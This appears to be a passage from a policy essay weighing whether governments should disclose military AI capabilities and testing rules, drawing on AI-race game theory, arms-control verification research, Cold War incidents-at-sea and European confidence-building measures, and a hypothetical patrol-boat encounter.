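*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, which describes a race to build very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so more safety always slows a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

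A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works, 1 − *e* if another team's system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that a team with an enmity of 0.4 thinks a rival's victory is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks the two are equally bad.

Take two teams with capabilities of 1.3 and 1.0, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2. Suppose first that each team knows both capabilities. If both chose full safety, the stronger team would win by 0.3 to 0. The weaker team could overtake it by lowering its safety to just under 0.7. It would then have almost a 70 per cent chance of a payoff of 1, which is better than the certain 0.5 it would get by letting the other team win. The stronger team therefore has to lower its safety to stay ahead.

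The stronger team can stop lowering its safety level at 0.6, which is the gap between the teams divided by the enmity. To win, the weaker team would have to go below 0.3, and its expected payoff would then also be below 0.3. Losing gives it an expected payoff of 0.3, from a 60 per cent chance of getting 0.5, so it has nothing to gain by going lower. The stronger team wins, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

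If each team knows only its own capability, the formula for two teams is *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*). The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.87 and still wins, and the chance of disaster falls to 13 per cent. If the teams don't know their own capabilities either, both choose full safety in this example, so there is no risk.

The result depends on the pair of teams. Averaged over all possible pairs, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

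| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners but usually lose, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is dangerous whenever the two teams are close, even if both are strong. Doubling the maximum capability cuts the chance that both teams are weak by about three quarters, but cuts the chance that they are close by only about half. Secrecy is therefore safer when capability matters a lot compared with corner-cutting. The first row of the table is the exception, because there most teams are weak enough to take risks when they don't know their rival's capability, and openness lets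 a team with a clear lead take fewer risks.

The teams in this model learn about capability but never see each other's safety level before choosing their own, so the model does not support the general warning against transparency that people sometimes cite it for. In the same example, if the stronger team published a rule of full safety and kept to it, the weaker team would cut its safety to just under 0.7 and win. The chance of disaster would fall from 40 to about 30 per cent, but the stronger team's expected payoff would also fall, from 0.6 to 0.35, so it would have no reason to publish the rule unless the weaker team adopted it too. If both teams kept to full safety, the stronger team's payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1 and the weaker team's from 0.3 to 0.5.

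### Races that depend partly on luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race between states developing a military technology, and include luck. They call the importance of a lead "decisiveness". By their formula, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6 and 88 per cent if it is 20.

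In the model, the danger is never greater when states know no one's capabilities, including their own, than when each knows only its own. Whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities as well depends on decisiveness. In one set of results, with an enmity of 0.9, this added knowledge reduces the danger when decisiveness is below about 6 and increases it when decisiveness is higher.

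Openness can slow a race or speed it up. A state that learns it is far behind sees little point in taking risks, but states that learn they are close both cut corners on safety to get ahead. As luck becomes more important, skipping a safety test adds less to a state's chance of winning, so the danger from a close race shrinks quickly. The danger from a weak state that knows only its own position shrinks more slowly.

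Emery-Xu and colleagues give a Cold War example of each effect. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40, and by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. Credible disclosure of the real Soviet number might have prevented some of this buildup. Disclosure sped up the race in the case of the satellite Sputnik, whose launch proved publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States then gave priority to a satellite programme that it had not been hurrying, and after one failed attempt in December 1957 it succeeded in January 1958.

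The two cases fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. The American missile programme kept growing for years after 1961, when American officials knew they were ahead, so mistaken fear can't have been the only cause. The cases are also mainly about how fast states built things, and they show much less about whether engineers skipped safety tests because of what they knew.

If the model is right, openness about capability should be fairly safe for most military AI in peacetime. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting in a race to build the next fighter jet or tank, even between bitter rivals, because the loser is only slightly worse off. A better target-recognition program is usually more like a new tank than like the first atomic bomb. Openness would be riskier if both sides were close to finishing a weapon they expected to decide a war.

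One extension of the model is less encouraging. The basic model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but two rival navies would both deploy their patrol boats. In the extension, the loser's carelessness also adds to the danger, and both states choose less safety because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

A large gap may not calm a bitter enemy either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) also model states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, and find that a state that is behind holds back from using a risky technology until it has caught up, if the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of that work as finding that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A government that advertises its lead to discourage a rival is therefore betting that the rival is not too hostile.

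### Seeing a rival stop

Information about restraint works differently. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models two firms that each advance a dangerous technology until they choose to stop permanently. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The risk disappears once both have stopped.

Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops. At some point, going further is no longer worth the risk for a firm whose rival has stopped. Neither firm goes beyond that point, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see it and stop too. Openness therefore limits the race but doesn't prevent it, since the technology always gets at least as far as a single firm without competitors would take it.

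Suppose news of a stop takes time to arrive. If the average delay is long enough, both firms may keep going until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would fall behind for too long before its rival followed. If the delay is short, and the risk and the harm from a rival's progress behave regularly enough, the firms always stop eventually, and they overshoot the limit by at most an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

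The more dangerous the technology, the more delay is tolerable. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, disaster strikes after one unit of time on average if the firms keep racing. Stopping first is worthwhile even if news of it takes up to 15 units on average to arrive, because a firm that keeps going will almost certainly lose everything. An ordinary drone update carries a small risk, so this form of restraint would require much better information about drones than about a technology that could end a civilisation.

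Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, and the outcome then depends on how much the firms trust each other. If trust is low, both firms always race. If it is moderate, they may either both stop on a common date or both race for ever. If it is high, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and two sensible firms are less likely to race for ever the more they trust each other.

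Faster news that a rival has stopped can keep a race going. In the paper's example, two firms might each see only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, they may still stop together on a common date. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race, because the wait for proof that the other has stopped is short enough to be tempting but still too long for either to risk stopping first. Below about 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

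Faster verification could stop two navies from carrying out an agreement to introduce longer trials on the same day. If neither could find out for years whether the other had complied, each might start on the agreed day. If they could find out within a few months, each might wait for confirmation, and neither would start. This would require extremely low trust, but trust is low in some military rivalries.

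Of the models here, this one is closest to the case for publishing safety practices, because a firm learns about its rival's restraint. But what the firm learns in the model is always true, whereas a testing directive states what officials should do, which they may not be doing. Fudenberg and Koh also say that the limit no longer holds if firms that stop can start again. A defence ministry that lengthens its trials can later shorten them.

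### Seeing a rival's progress late

In September 2026 the same economists published a second model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), in which firms can slow down, pause and start again. A safety line moves forward at a steady rate as researchers and institutions learn to manage the technology. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of the line. Two firms that keep level with the line are "pacing".

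Whether pacing can last depends mainly on how dangerous it is to run ahead. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and the safety line moves at half the firms' top speed. If the risk of disaster from racing is below 0.5 per unit of time, the firms can't sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, they may pace or race. Above 1, they can sustain pacing, and racing regardless of circumstances no longer makes sense.

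So far, each firm has been assumed to see the other's progress immediately. Suppose instead that each can hide its latest work for a fixed time, as AI companies do when they use a model internally before releasing it. A firm that speeds up will build a lead before its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. A longer delay allows a bigger lead, which makes speeding up more tempting. When the risk is in the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough.

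The longest tolerable delay can be very sensitive to the risk. With the same figures, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk of 0.9 whenever a firm is ahead of the line, their formula gives a maximum of about 0.61 units of time. If the risk is a third lower, at 0.6, the maximum falls to about 0.09, or about a seventh as long.

Knowing a rival's capability helps in this model, whereas it often makes things worse in the one by Armstrong and colleagues, because these firms can respond to what they learn. A team that knows its rival's capability at the start of a one-off contest learns only how hard it must compete. Over a longer race, regular news of the rival's progress lets a team see whether the rival is still holding back. Two militaries in a long peacetime competition seem closer to the second situation, but an annual report on software that changes every two weeks would leave plenty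 of time to build a hidden lead.

Fudenberg and Koh propose that firms let outside evaluators track their unreleased models, which would shorten the delay. A published testing rule doesn't shorten it, because the rule doesn't reveal what the military has recently built.

### Warnings that inform competitors

Disclosing a danger can help people defend against it, but it may also show a competitor what the discloser has achieved. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and began helping defenders repair them. Readers of the announcement also learned that Anthropic had a model good enough to find them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this case to introduce a model of two AI laboratories.

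A laboratory that finds proof of a danger must decide whether to publish a warning. Defenders who read it can reduce the chance of an accident that would hurt both the laboratory and its rival. The rival can then keep to its schedule or speed up, which raises the chance of an accident. The warning does not directly reveal the first laboratory's progress, but advanced projects are more likely to turn up dangers, so the rival may see it as a sign of a breakthrough. In Ding's numerical example, the rival initially puts the chance of a breakthrough at 22 per cent and gains from speeding up once that figure passes 60 per cent. Learning of a danger from a randomly chosen test would raise it to 70 per cent.

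Unlike the results of a random test, voluntary warnings depend on which laboratories choose to give them. More advanced laboratories have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. The rival knows this and treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence that a laboratory is advanced than a compulsory report. Under many conditions, it speeds up after some warnings but not others.

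If reducing the risk of the shared accident is a laboratory's only reason to warn, voluntary warnings make an accident less likely overall, even though they provoke the rival. The laboratory would keep quiet if the provocation outweighed the protection. An outside reward for warning, such as a subsidy or good publicity, can undo this:

| Outside reward for warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points |
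|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

A moderate reward is useful because it leads laboratories to issue warnings they would otherwise withhold, but a large one causes so much haste that silence would be safer. The last row adds a way for a laboratory to warn defenders without the rival finding out. Some advanced laboratories use it, so a public warning then gives the rival much less reason to speed up.

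Governments also get outside rewards for openness. Zhu and Su accused Washington of using its rules to gain prestige, which would be a reward similar to Ding's subsidy. If a defence ministry announces dangers mainly to look responsible, its warnings may do less good than those of a ministry that only wants to prevent accidents.

A confidential warning in this sense would go to allies, manufacturers or a technical body that could fix the fault. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents through which each government would instead warn its competitor directly. That may be the right choice when the competitor needs the warning most, for example if both navies use software with the same fault, but it doesn't avoid the problem that Ding describes.

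### Whether results about firms apply to states

Emery-Xu and colleagues model states, as do Stafford and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues write about development teams. Ding writes about companies, as do Fudenberg and Koh in both of their papers. Fudenberg and Koh mention only in footnotes that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

In these models, a disaster ruins everyone, so one side will slow down when it sees the other do so. For this to hold between the United States and China, an accident would have to hurt both countries. If an American drone crashes on an American base, China loses nothing. The United States then has its own reasons to be careful, but China has no reason to slow down in response. The models fit best where an accident could draw both countries into a crisis, such as a collision between patrol boats or a false warning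 of an attack.

Militaries may also gain less than companies from racing together. In the second model by Fudenberg and Koh, both firms earn more when they advance equally, but two militaries that improve at the same rate may end up no safer than before. By the model's formula, rivals that gain less from racing together could sustain pacing at a lower level of danger. However, a government that fears invasion feels much more enmity toward its rival than a company that fears losing customers, and greater enmity makes races more dangerous in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

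Each competitor in these models is also a single decision-maker with consistent aims. A defence ministry is divided between people who test weapons and people who want them sooner. Published guidance can support the testers, but none of these models includes that effect.

### Enough access to check, but not enough to attack

The models of races leave out another risk of openness, that a rival can use the disclosed information in a war. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman make this risk central to their explanation of why states so seldom agree to limit their arms. Two states would often be better off if both spent less on weapons. But each must be able to check that the other is complying, and the information that proves compliance may also show where the other is vulnerable. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring would reassure one state without endangering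 the other.

Some invented numbers show how this can fail. Suppose each visit to a drone base has a 10 per cent chance of exposing any cheating and a 3 per cent chance of revealing a weakness. The visiting state wants at least an 80 per cent chance of catching a cheat, which takes 16 visits. Those visits have a 39 per cent chance of revealing a weakness. If the host will accept no more than a 20 per cent risk, it can allow only seven visits, which would give a 52 per cent chance of catching a cheat. No number of visits satisfies both governments. If a better procedure cut the chance of revealing a weakness to 1 per cent per visit, 16 visits would carry a 15 per cent risk, and both governments could accept them.

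In the theory, only one side arms, but an online appendix by Coe and Vaynman extends it to two states that may both arm, with the same main results. Better technology doesn't necessarily help. Small satellites and AI can make an agreement easier to monitor, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that they can also make espionage more effective. In the example, a sensor that doubled the chance of catching a cheat would help only if it didn't also double the chance of finding a weakness.

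AI is harder than missiles to inspect without exposing other secrets, because militaries build it into so many other systems. An inspector can count missile silos without learning much about the rest of the military. To check how a battle management system chooses targets, an inspector might have to see the radar feeds, the maps and the units connected to it.

An article in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to agreements on AI, but warns about the comparison with nuclear agreements. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equal and vulnerable to each other. A race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. That concern is about the most powerful AI systems. It applies much less to a navy's collision-avoidance software, which nobody expects to give one country lasting dominance.

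Publishing a testing rule reveals far less than admitting an inspector, so it largely avoids this danger, but it also loses most of the assurance that inspection provides. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that governments will find it easy to publish general rules and hard to publish evidence that they follow them, which is a fair description of the American record since 2019.

### Whether an enemy could exploit the rules

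Soldiers have a more practical objection. If an enemy knows when a weapon will hold its fire, it can create that situation. Suppose an army announces that its drones break off an attack whenever they detect a civilian vehicle within 50 metres. An enemy commander might then park a bus beside every missile launcher, which would protect the launchers and put civilians in danger. Similarly, an enemy that knows boats must wait for an operator's approval knows to jam the radio link first.

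Published test limits, like published test failures, show an enemy which conditions to wait for. A navy that has tested its patrol boats only in waves of up to two metres may be right to share that limit with its own captains and no one else.

Process rules are much less useful to an enemy. Knowing that three senior officials must approve a weapon, or that engineers must retest it after a major update, doesn't help anyone jam it. Most of Directive 3000.09 consists of rules like these. Even its rule on human judgment is too vague to give an enemy a fixed limit to exploit.

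Publishing process rules carries some risk. An enemy could introduce new decoys just before an offensive, hoping to trigger new senior reviews and delay the American response. The Pentagon could waive the reviews in an emergency, so the enemy might gain little. Governments can reduce the risk further by publishing the steps but keeping the timetable secret.

Secrecy may also protect operational limits less than commanders hope. In a long war, an enemy can watch drones and learn when they hold their fire. Publication would matter most at the start, before either side had much experience of the other's weapons. A government that wants to reassure a rival could therefore publish specific limits for peacetime encounters, where the danger is an accident, and keep its wartime limits classified.

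Publishing good test methods is different because an enemy can benefit by using them, as Horowitz and Scharre feared. A rival's better testing benefits the publishing state in peacetime but harms it if war comes. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest a deal in which a leading state shares some of its technical discoveries with a state that is behind, which agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a deal can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being first are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is within certain limits.

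Taken together, this work supports premise 5 for process rules and much less for capabilities, inspections and wartime limits:

| What a government discloses | Predicted effect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, when rivals can't respond to each other | Close rivals cut corners, while distant ones may relax | More dangerous than secrecy if small leads decide the race and enmity is high (Emery-Xu and colleagues) |
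| Capability, when rivals can respond | Restraint becomes easier to sustain | The danger is moderate and the news arrives quickly (Fudenberg and Koh) |
| Proof that it has stopped or slowed down | The rival slows down too | The rival shares the danger, and stopping is hard to reverse; if trust is low, somewhat faster news can make things worse (Fudenberg and Koh) |
| Testing and approval rules | Some reassurance, at little military cost | The rival believes the rules and has reason to match them |
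| A newly discovered danger | Defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may speed up | Safer on balance if the discloser mainly wants to prevent a shared accident (Ding) |
| Access for inspectors | Strong reassurance, but possible exposure of weaknesses | Enough access to catch cheating must reveal less than the host can tolerate (Coe and Vaynman) |
| Limits on when weapons may fire | Strong reassurance in peacetime, but help to an enemy in war | Safest if the limits cover only peacetime encounters |

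## What earlier military transparency measures achieved and how they would apply to AI

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on limits for peacetime encounters at sea, after several collisions between their warships. Advocates of confidence-building for military AI often cite that agreement and later ones that opened European armies and airspace to foreign inspectors. These measures worked best when they covered conduct the other side could see, so it is unclear how much similar measures can do about software.

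### Rules for ships that meet at sea

The Incidents at Sea Agreement bars American and Soviet (now Russian) ships and aircraft from simulating attacks on each other, for instance by aiming guns or missile launchers. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, it has no rules for encounters between submarines because the United States insisted on leaving them out. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the navies must also give each other three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, share information about incidents through their naval attachés, and meet once a year.

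*Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016) reports that incidents "dropped off substantially" in the first decade, but gives no counts. The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and Soviet ships harassed the Americans and Japanese searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. The admiral commanding the US Pacific Fleet recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out", and the harassment stopped.

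The navies kept the talks narrow. Before the first annual review, in 1973, the head of the American delegation ordered its members to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets". The navies also kept the talks private so that officers could admit mistakes without embarrassing their governments. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* records that twelve NATO members eventually signed such agreements with the Soviet Union.

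The American agreement has weaknesses. It sets no minimum distance between ships, and pilots still fly dangerously close to them. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft made low passes over an American destroyer in the Baltic, the U.S. Naval Institute reported. The two navies still held their annual talks in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). A year later, with Russia at war in Ukraine, Winkler noted the lack of publicity for the agreement's fiftieth anniversary in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022).

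The United States and China have had less success. Their 1998 agreement on maritime safety copied much of the Soviet one, including private annual talks, but according to another article from the U.S. Naval Institute, it left out the signals that American and Soviet captains used to tell each other what they intended. The two countries signed another memorandum on air and sea encounters in 2014, but incidents continued. One likely reason is that the American and Soviet navies both wanted to sail freely on the high seas, whereas China objects to much American naval activity near its coast. Rules for preventing accidents do little to stop Chinese ships from crowding American ones, because the Chinese ships often do it on purpose.

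### Troops, doctrine and aerial photographs in Europe

European governments exchanged far more military information. In Stockholm in 1986, they made the Helsinki Final Act's voluntary notices of military exercises compulsory. They expanded these measures in the Vienna Document, adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011. The 57 participating states are supposed to send each other yearly data on their forces and defence plans. They must give 42 days' notice of exercises with 9,000 or more troops, invite observers to those with 13,000 or more, and accept up to three inspections a year.

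Military transparency measures worked well at first. In August 1987, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, which the Soviet Union would not have allowed a few years earlier. In early 1990, senior officers from 35 states spent three weeks in Vienna explaining their military doctrines to each other. These meetings are the closest precedent for publishing military AI doctrine.

Russia later learned to work around the Vienna Document's rules. In 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for an exercise, just below the number that would have required observers, but Western governments thought the true figure was several times higher. In February 2022, Ukraine used the document to demand an explanation for the Russian forces on its border, but Russia did not answer and then invaded. Russia has since stopped sending its annual data.

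The Open Skies Treaty let its members photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft. President Eisenhower proposed this in 1955, but the Soviet Union rejected it as espionage. Twenty-five states signed a treaty in 1992, and it took effect ten years later. Members flew more than 1,500 missions before the United States left in 2020, complaining of Russian restrictions on flights. Russia left in 2021.

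It is hard to say what the flights achieved. In *Promoting Peace with Information* (2006), Lindley found hardly any documented case in which they changed a government's view of a threat. The exception was a separate agreement between Hungary and Romania. In March 1990, almost 20,000 ethnic Hungarians and Romanians fought in the Transylvanian town of Tirgu Mures. The following year, the two governments took three days to settle the main points of an open-skies deal that allowed each side four flights a year. Hungary's negotiator called the effects "enormous". Lindley thought that four flights provided as much the appearance of transparency as actual transparency, but that the appearance helped persuade both publics that peace would last.

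### Arms sales and nuclear locks

The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991, after Iraq invaded Kuwait with an army built largely on imports. Governments report their yearly imports and exports of seven kinds of major weapons, from tanks to warships. More than 170 have reported at least once. Participation peaked at 126 states in the reports for 2001 and fell by more than half by the late 2010s. China stopped reporting for about a decade because the United States had reported its arms sales to Taiwan.

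Every sale in the register has a buyer and a seller, so anyone can compare their two reports. A military's software updates can't be checked this way, because nobody outside it has a matching record. The register now has a category for armed drones, but it counts them the same way whether or not they choose their own targets.

Publishing arms data has never been enough to stop a determined aggressor. The League of Nations published an *Armaments Yearbook* long before the UN had an arms register. The yearbook's last edition came out in the summer of 1940, during the German conquest of western Europe, according to World Politics Review's *The Decline of Security Transparency Is Making the World Less Safe*.

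American disclosures about nuclear safety are a closer parallel to publishing test practices. In 1962 the Kennedy administration ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for nuclear weapons in Europe. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described such safeguards in a public speech and suggested that the Soviet Union adopt its own. In 1971 both governments promised to maintain and improve their precautions against accidental or unauthorised use.

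The Soviet Union later fitted comparable locks. How much it owed to the American example is unclear, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep weapons out of the hands of local commanders. But the United States could share the idea at almost no risk, since knowing that a lock exists does not help anyone bypass it. Practical help required much more trust, and the United States did not supply Russia with safer rail cars and protective covers for moving warheads until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

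### Whether openness caused the calm

Governments signed most of these agreements when relations between them were already improving. Nixon and Brezhnev concluded the naval agreement at the same 1972 summit as their first limits on nuclear missiles. The Vienna Document, the UN register and the Open Skies Treaty all date from 1990 to 1992. If tension fell after an agreement, the improving relations may have caused both. Governments also tend to act after an unusually bad run of incidents, and a quieter period would often follow anyway.

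Lindley tried to isolate the effect of information by tracing events in four UN peacekeeping operations and five crises managed by the Concert of Europe, the great powers' forum after 1814. Transparency helped more often than it hurt, but the effect was usually moderate. In one crisis, over Poland and Saxony, revealing information worked as a threat. Austria, Britain and France made a secret alliance and told Russia about it the next day, which forced Russia and Prussia to back down.

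Information calmed people most when they knew little and were not too suspicious to believe what they heard. In Cambodia, UN radio dispelled a rumour that the pencils in polling stations would transmit each person's vote to satellites, and turnout reached 90 per cent. On the Golan Heights, inspectors added little because Israel and Syria already watched each other closely. In Cyprus, the two sides argued over whether work on a fortification was a permitted repair or a prohibited upgrade. UN reports often failed to settle these arguments because each side expected the worst of the other.

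Military AI meets Lindley's first condition, since rivals know very little about each other's testing. The Cyprus dispute suggests that it may not meet the second. Observers can at least see a concrete wall, but outsiders can't tell whether a software change is a repair or an upgrade.

Another way to address the timing problem is to see which measures survived when relations worsened. The naval agreement held in 1983, one of the tensest years of the Cold War, while the Vienna Document and Open Skies broke down as relations between Russia and the West deteriorated. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among nuclear agreements, where broad, intrusive arrangements often failed but modest bilateral agreements to announce missile launches lasted.

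States can also reach narrow agreements when they are on bad terms. The American and Russian air forces set up a communications link over Syria while their governments backed opposing sides, and the United States told Russia where its special forces were so that Russia would not bomb them. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists the arrangement as still in force in January 2020. Other channels have been more fragile. gCaptain (2026) reported in February that the two countries had agreed to restore high-level military contacts, which had been suspended since late 2021. They had gone without these contacts through four years of war in Ukraine.

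Agreements may last simply because they require little. Still, both navies and both air forces had an immediate interest in avoiding collisions, whatever they thought of each other. Navies with uncrewed boats would have the same interest.

### What the proposals for AI would involve

Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 paper for CNAS used the naval agreement as the model for an "international autonomous incidents agreement". States would write down how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and set up a hotline. Such an agreement is attractive because other states can see what a ship does even though they can't read its code.

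In their view, the ideal rule is one that a state would hurt itself by breaking. For example, a country could announce on its own that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will fire back. If every navy did the same, none would have a reason to fire first. As a warning, they cite the rule before the First World War that warships had to stop merchant ships and see to the safety of their crews before sinking them. Navies abandoned it because a submarine that surfaced to do this risked being sunk itself.

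Horowitz and Scharre also raise several measures for study, without endorsing any. Militaries could mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals that show how autonomous they are, and keep them out of some areas. They could publish their testing procedures without the results for particular weapons, much as the United States already promotes legal reviews of new weapons but does not release them. States could then agree on common test standards, or pay for joint civilian research on AI safety.

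Miotto starts from the Vienna Document and sets software aside, arguing that if a neighbour sends a self-navigating drone to patrol the border, a government will care more about why the drone is there than about how well its software works. States could therefore add military AI to the defence plans, research budgets and doctrines they already exchange, and let senior officers question each other about them at doctrine seminars. They could also demonstrate new AI-equipped vehicles to foreign officers, as the Vienna Document requires for new types of major weapons.

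Miotto would also extend the Vienna Document's procedure for hazardous incidents. If a drone strayed across a border because its navigation failed, a named contact would explain this to the neighbour at once. Afterwards, states would record the place, the type of system and the nature of the failure in a shared repository. The proposal leaves out warships, which the Vienna Document does not cover. Because of the war in Ukraine, Miotto doubts that states will update the document soon.

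Puscas drew up ten proposals for UNIDIR and asked diplomats from every UN regional group to score them at a workshop in May 2024. The diplomats rated each one from 1 (none) to 4 (high) on how acceptable it would be to governments and how much good it would do.

| Proposal | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
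| Hold military talks on situations that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on limits for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a UN expert group on confidence-building | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The differences are small, and the workshop did not represent all states. But the diplomats most favoured a measure that a government can carry out alone, while they expected limits on dangerous uses to do more good but be harder to accept. Publishing test practice was popular but seemed only moderately useful. The diplomats rated military talks as both acceptable and useful, perhaps because talks require no commitments.

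Puscas also gives a reason to doubt that an incident repository would receive many reports. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to report on their own activities, but their reports have been few and inconsistent, mainly because governments are unwilling to write them. Some reports are wrong only because officials were short of time or did not consult each other, and a rival might easily mistake these errors for lies.

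### Two patrol boats in disputed waters

Suppose that a northern and a southern country claim the same reef, and each patrols it with uncrewed boats. Two opposing boats are two nautical miles apart and heading straight for each other at 30 knots each, so they will meet in two minutes. The northern boat turns away late, and the southern boat's software classifies this as an attempt to ram and opens fire.

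A year earlier, the north published its test procedures, which include trials against small craft that turn without warning. Publishing them helps if southern engineers copied the trials and found that their own boat misreads late turns, or if southern admirals felt less need to rush the boat into service. It does not help during the two minutes.

At a doctrine seminar and demonstration, northern officers explain that their boats are there to watch the reef and show that one stops on command. Southern commanders may then be less inclined to expect a ramming and to configure their own boat's software for one. They still can't tell whether the northern boat has another mode that the north chose not to demonstrate.

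The north gives four days' notice of where its boat will patrol. The south can then send its own boat elsewhere or have an officer watch the video. Northern politicians may object that a country should not have to announce patrols in its own waters. Diplomats could add a clause stating that notices do not affect either side's claim. The Antarctic Treaty has a similar clause for territorial claims in Antarctica.

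If both countries agree to treat the reef as an off-limits area for autonomous boats, the boats never meet. This is the surest remedy and probably the hardest to agree on, because staying away can look like giving up a claim to the reef. Horowitz and Scharre expect such areas to work best where both sides already accept that there is a dispute and have some arrangement for keeping their forces apart.

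A flashing light can mark the northern boat as steering itself, so a southern officer who sees it knows that nobody aboard will understand a warning shot. But the north could switch the light on during deliberate harassment and blame the software afterwards. Even when the light is used honestly, the south could wrongly conclude that no operator is watching.

Rules for passing would require both boats to turn to starboard early and keep their guns pointed away, which could prevent the clash outright. Existing collision rules tell ships that meet head-on to turn to starboard, and Pedrozo (2012), in *U.S.-China Incidents at Sea*, quotes a US chief of naval operations who considered those rules adequate for dealing with China. However, they were written for ships with crews and require a proper look-out "by sight and hearing".

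Rules for software also need exact numbers where a captain could use judgment. If the rule were that each boat must stay 500 metres from the other, the south could drive the northern boat off the reef by repeatedly sailing towards it. The navies would therefore also have to decide which boat gives way.

Under a promise not to fire first, the southern boat would hold its fire unless the northern one shot at it. Keeping the promise depends on how reliably the software recognises gunfire, which a rival can't see. If each boat has a 1 per cent chance per meeting of mistaking something harmless, such as a flare, for a shot, the chance of at least one such mistake in 50 meetings is 63 per cent. If each boat's error rate is 0.1 per cent, the chance of a mistake over 50 meetings falls to just under 10 per cent.

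Two minutes is too short for admirals to talk by telephone, so a hotline can only stop the fight from spreading. The south could quickly tell the north that its boat fired by mistake and that it has recalled the others. A joint record of the incident might then show both navies that late turns confuse their software. Officers could review the boats' tracks in private at the annual meeting, as the Americans and Soviets did with their ships.

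None of this would bind coast guards or fishing boats, which are common in the South China Sea, unless the agreement named them. There may also be a political drawback. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that a Soviet-style agreement would raise the Chinese navy's standing by treating it as the American navy's equal. That objection has weakened since China's navy became the largest in the world by number of ships.

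### Which proposals depend on software

| Proposal | What a rival could observe | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Off-limits areas | Whether boats go in | Very little |
| Rules for passing and aiming | Courses, distances and where guns point | How the boat would act in a situation that has not come up |
| Advance notice | Whether boats appear where and when announced | What they are there for |
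| Demonstrations | What the system does that day | Its other modes, and later versions |
| Exchanges of doctrine and budgets | Whether purchases and exercises fit | Whether officers follow the doctrine |
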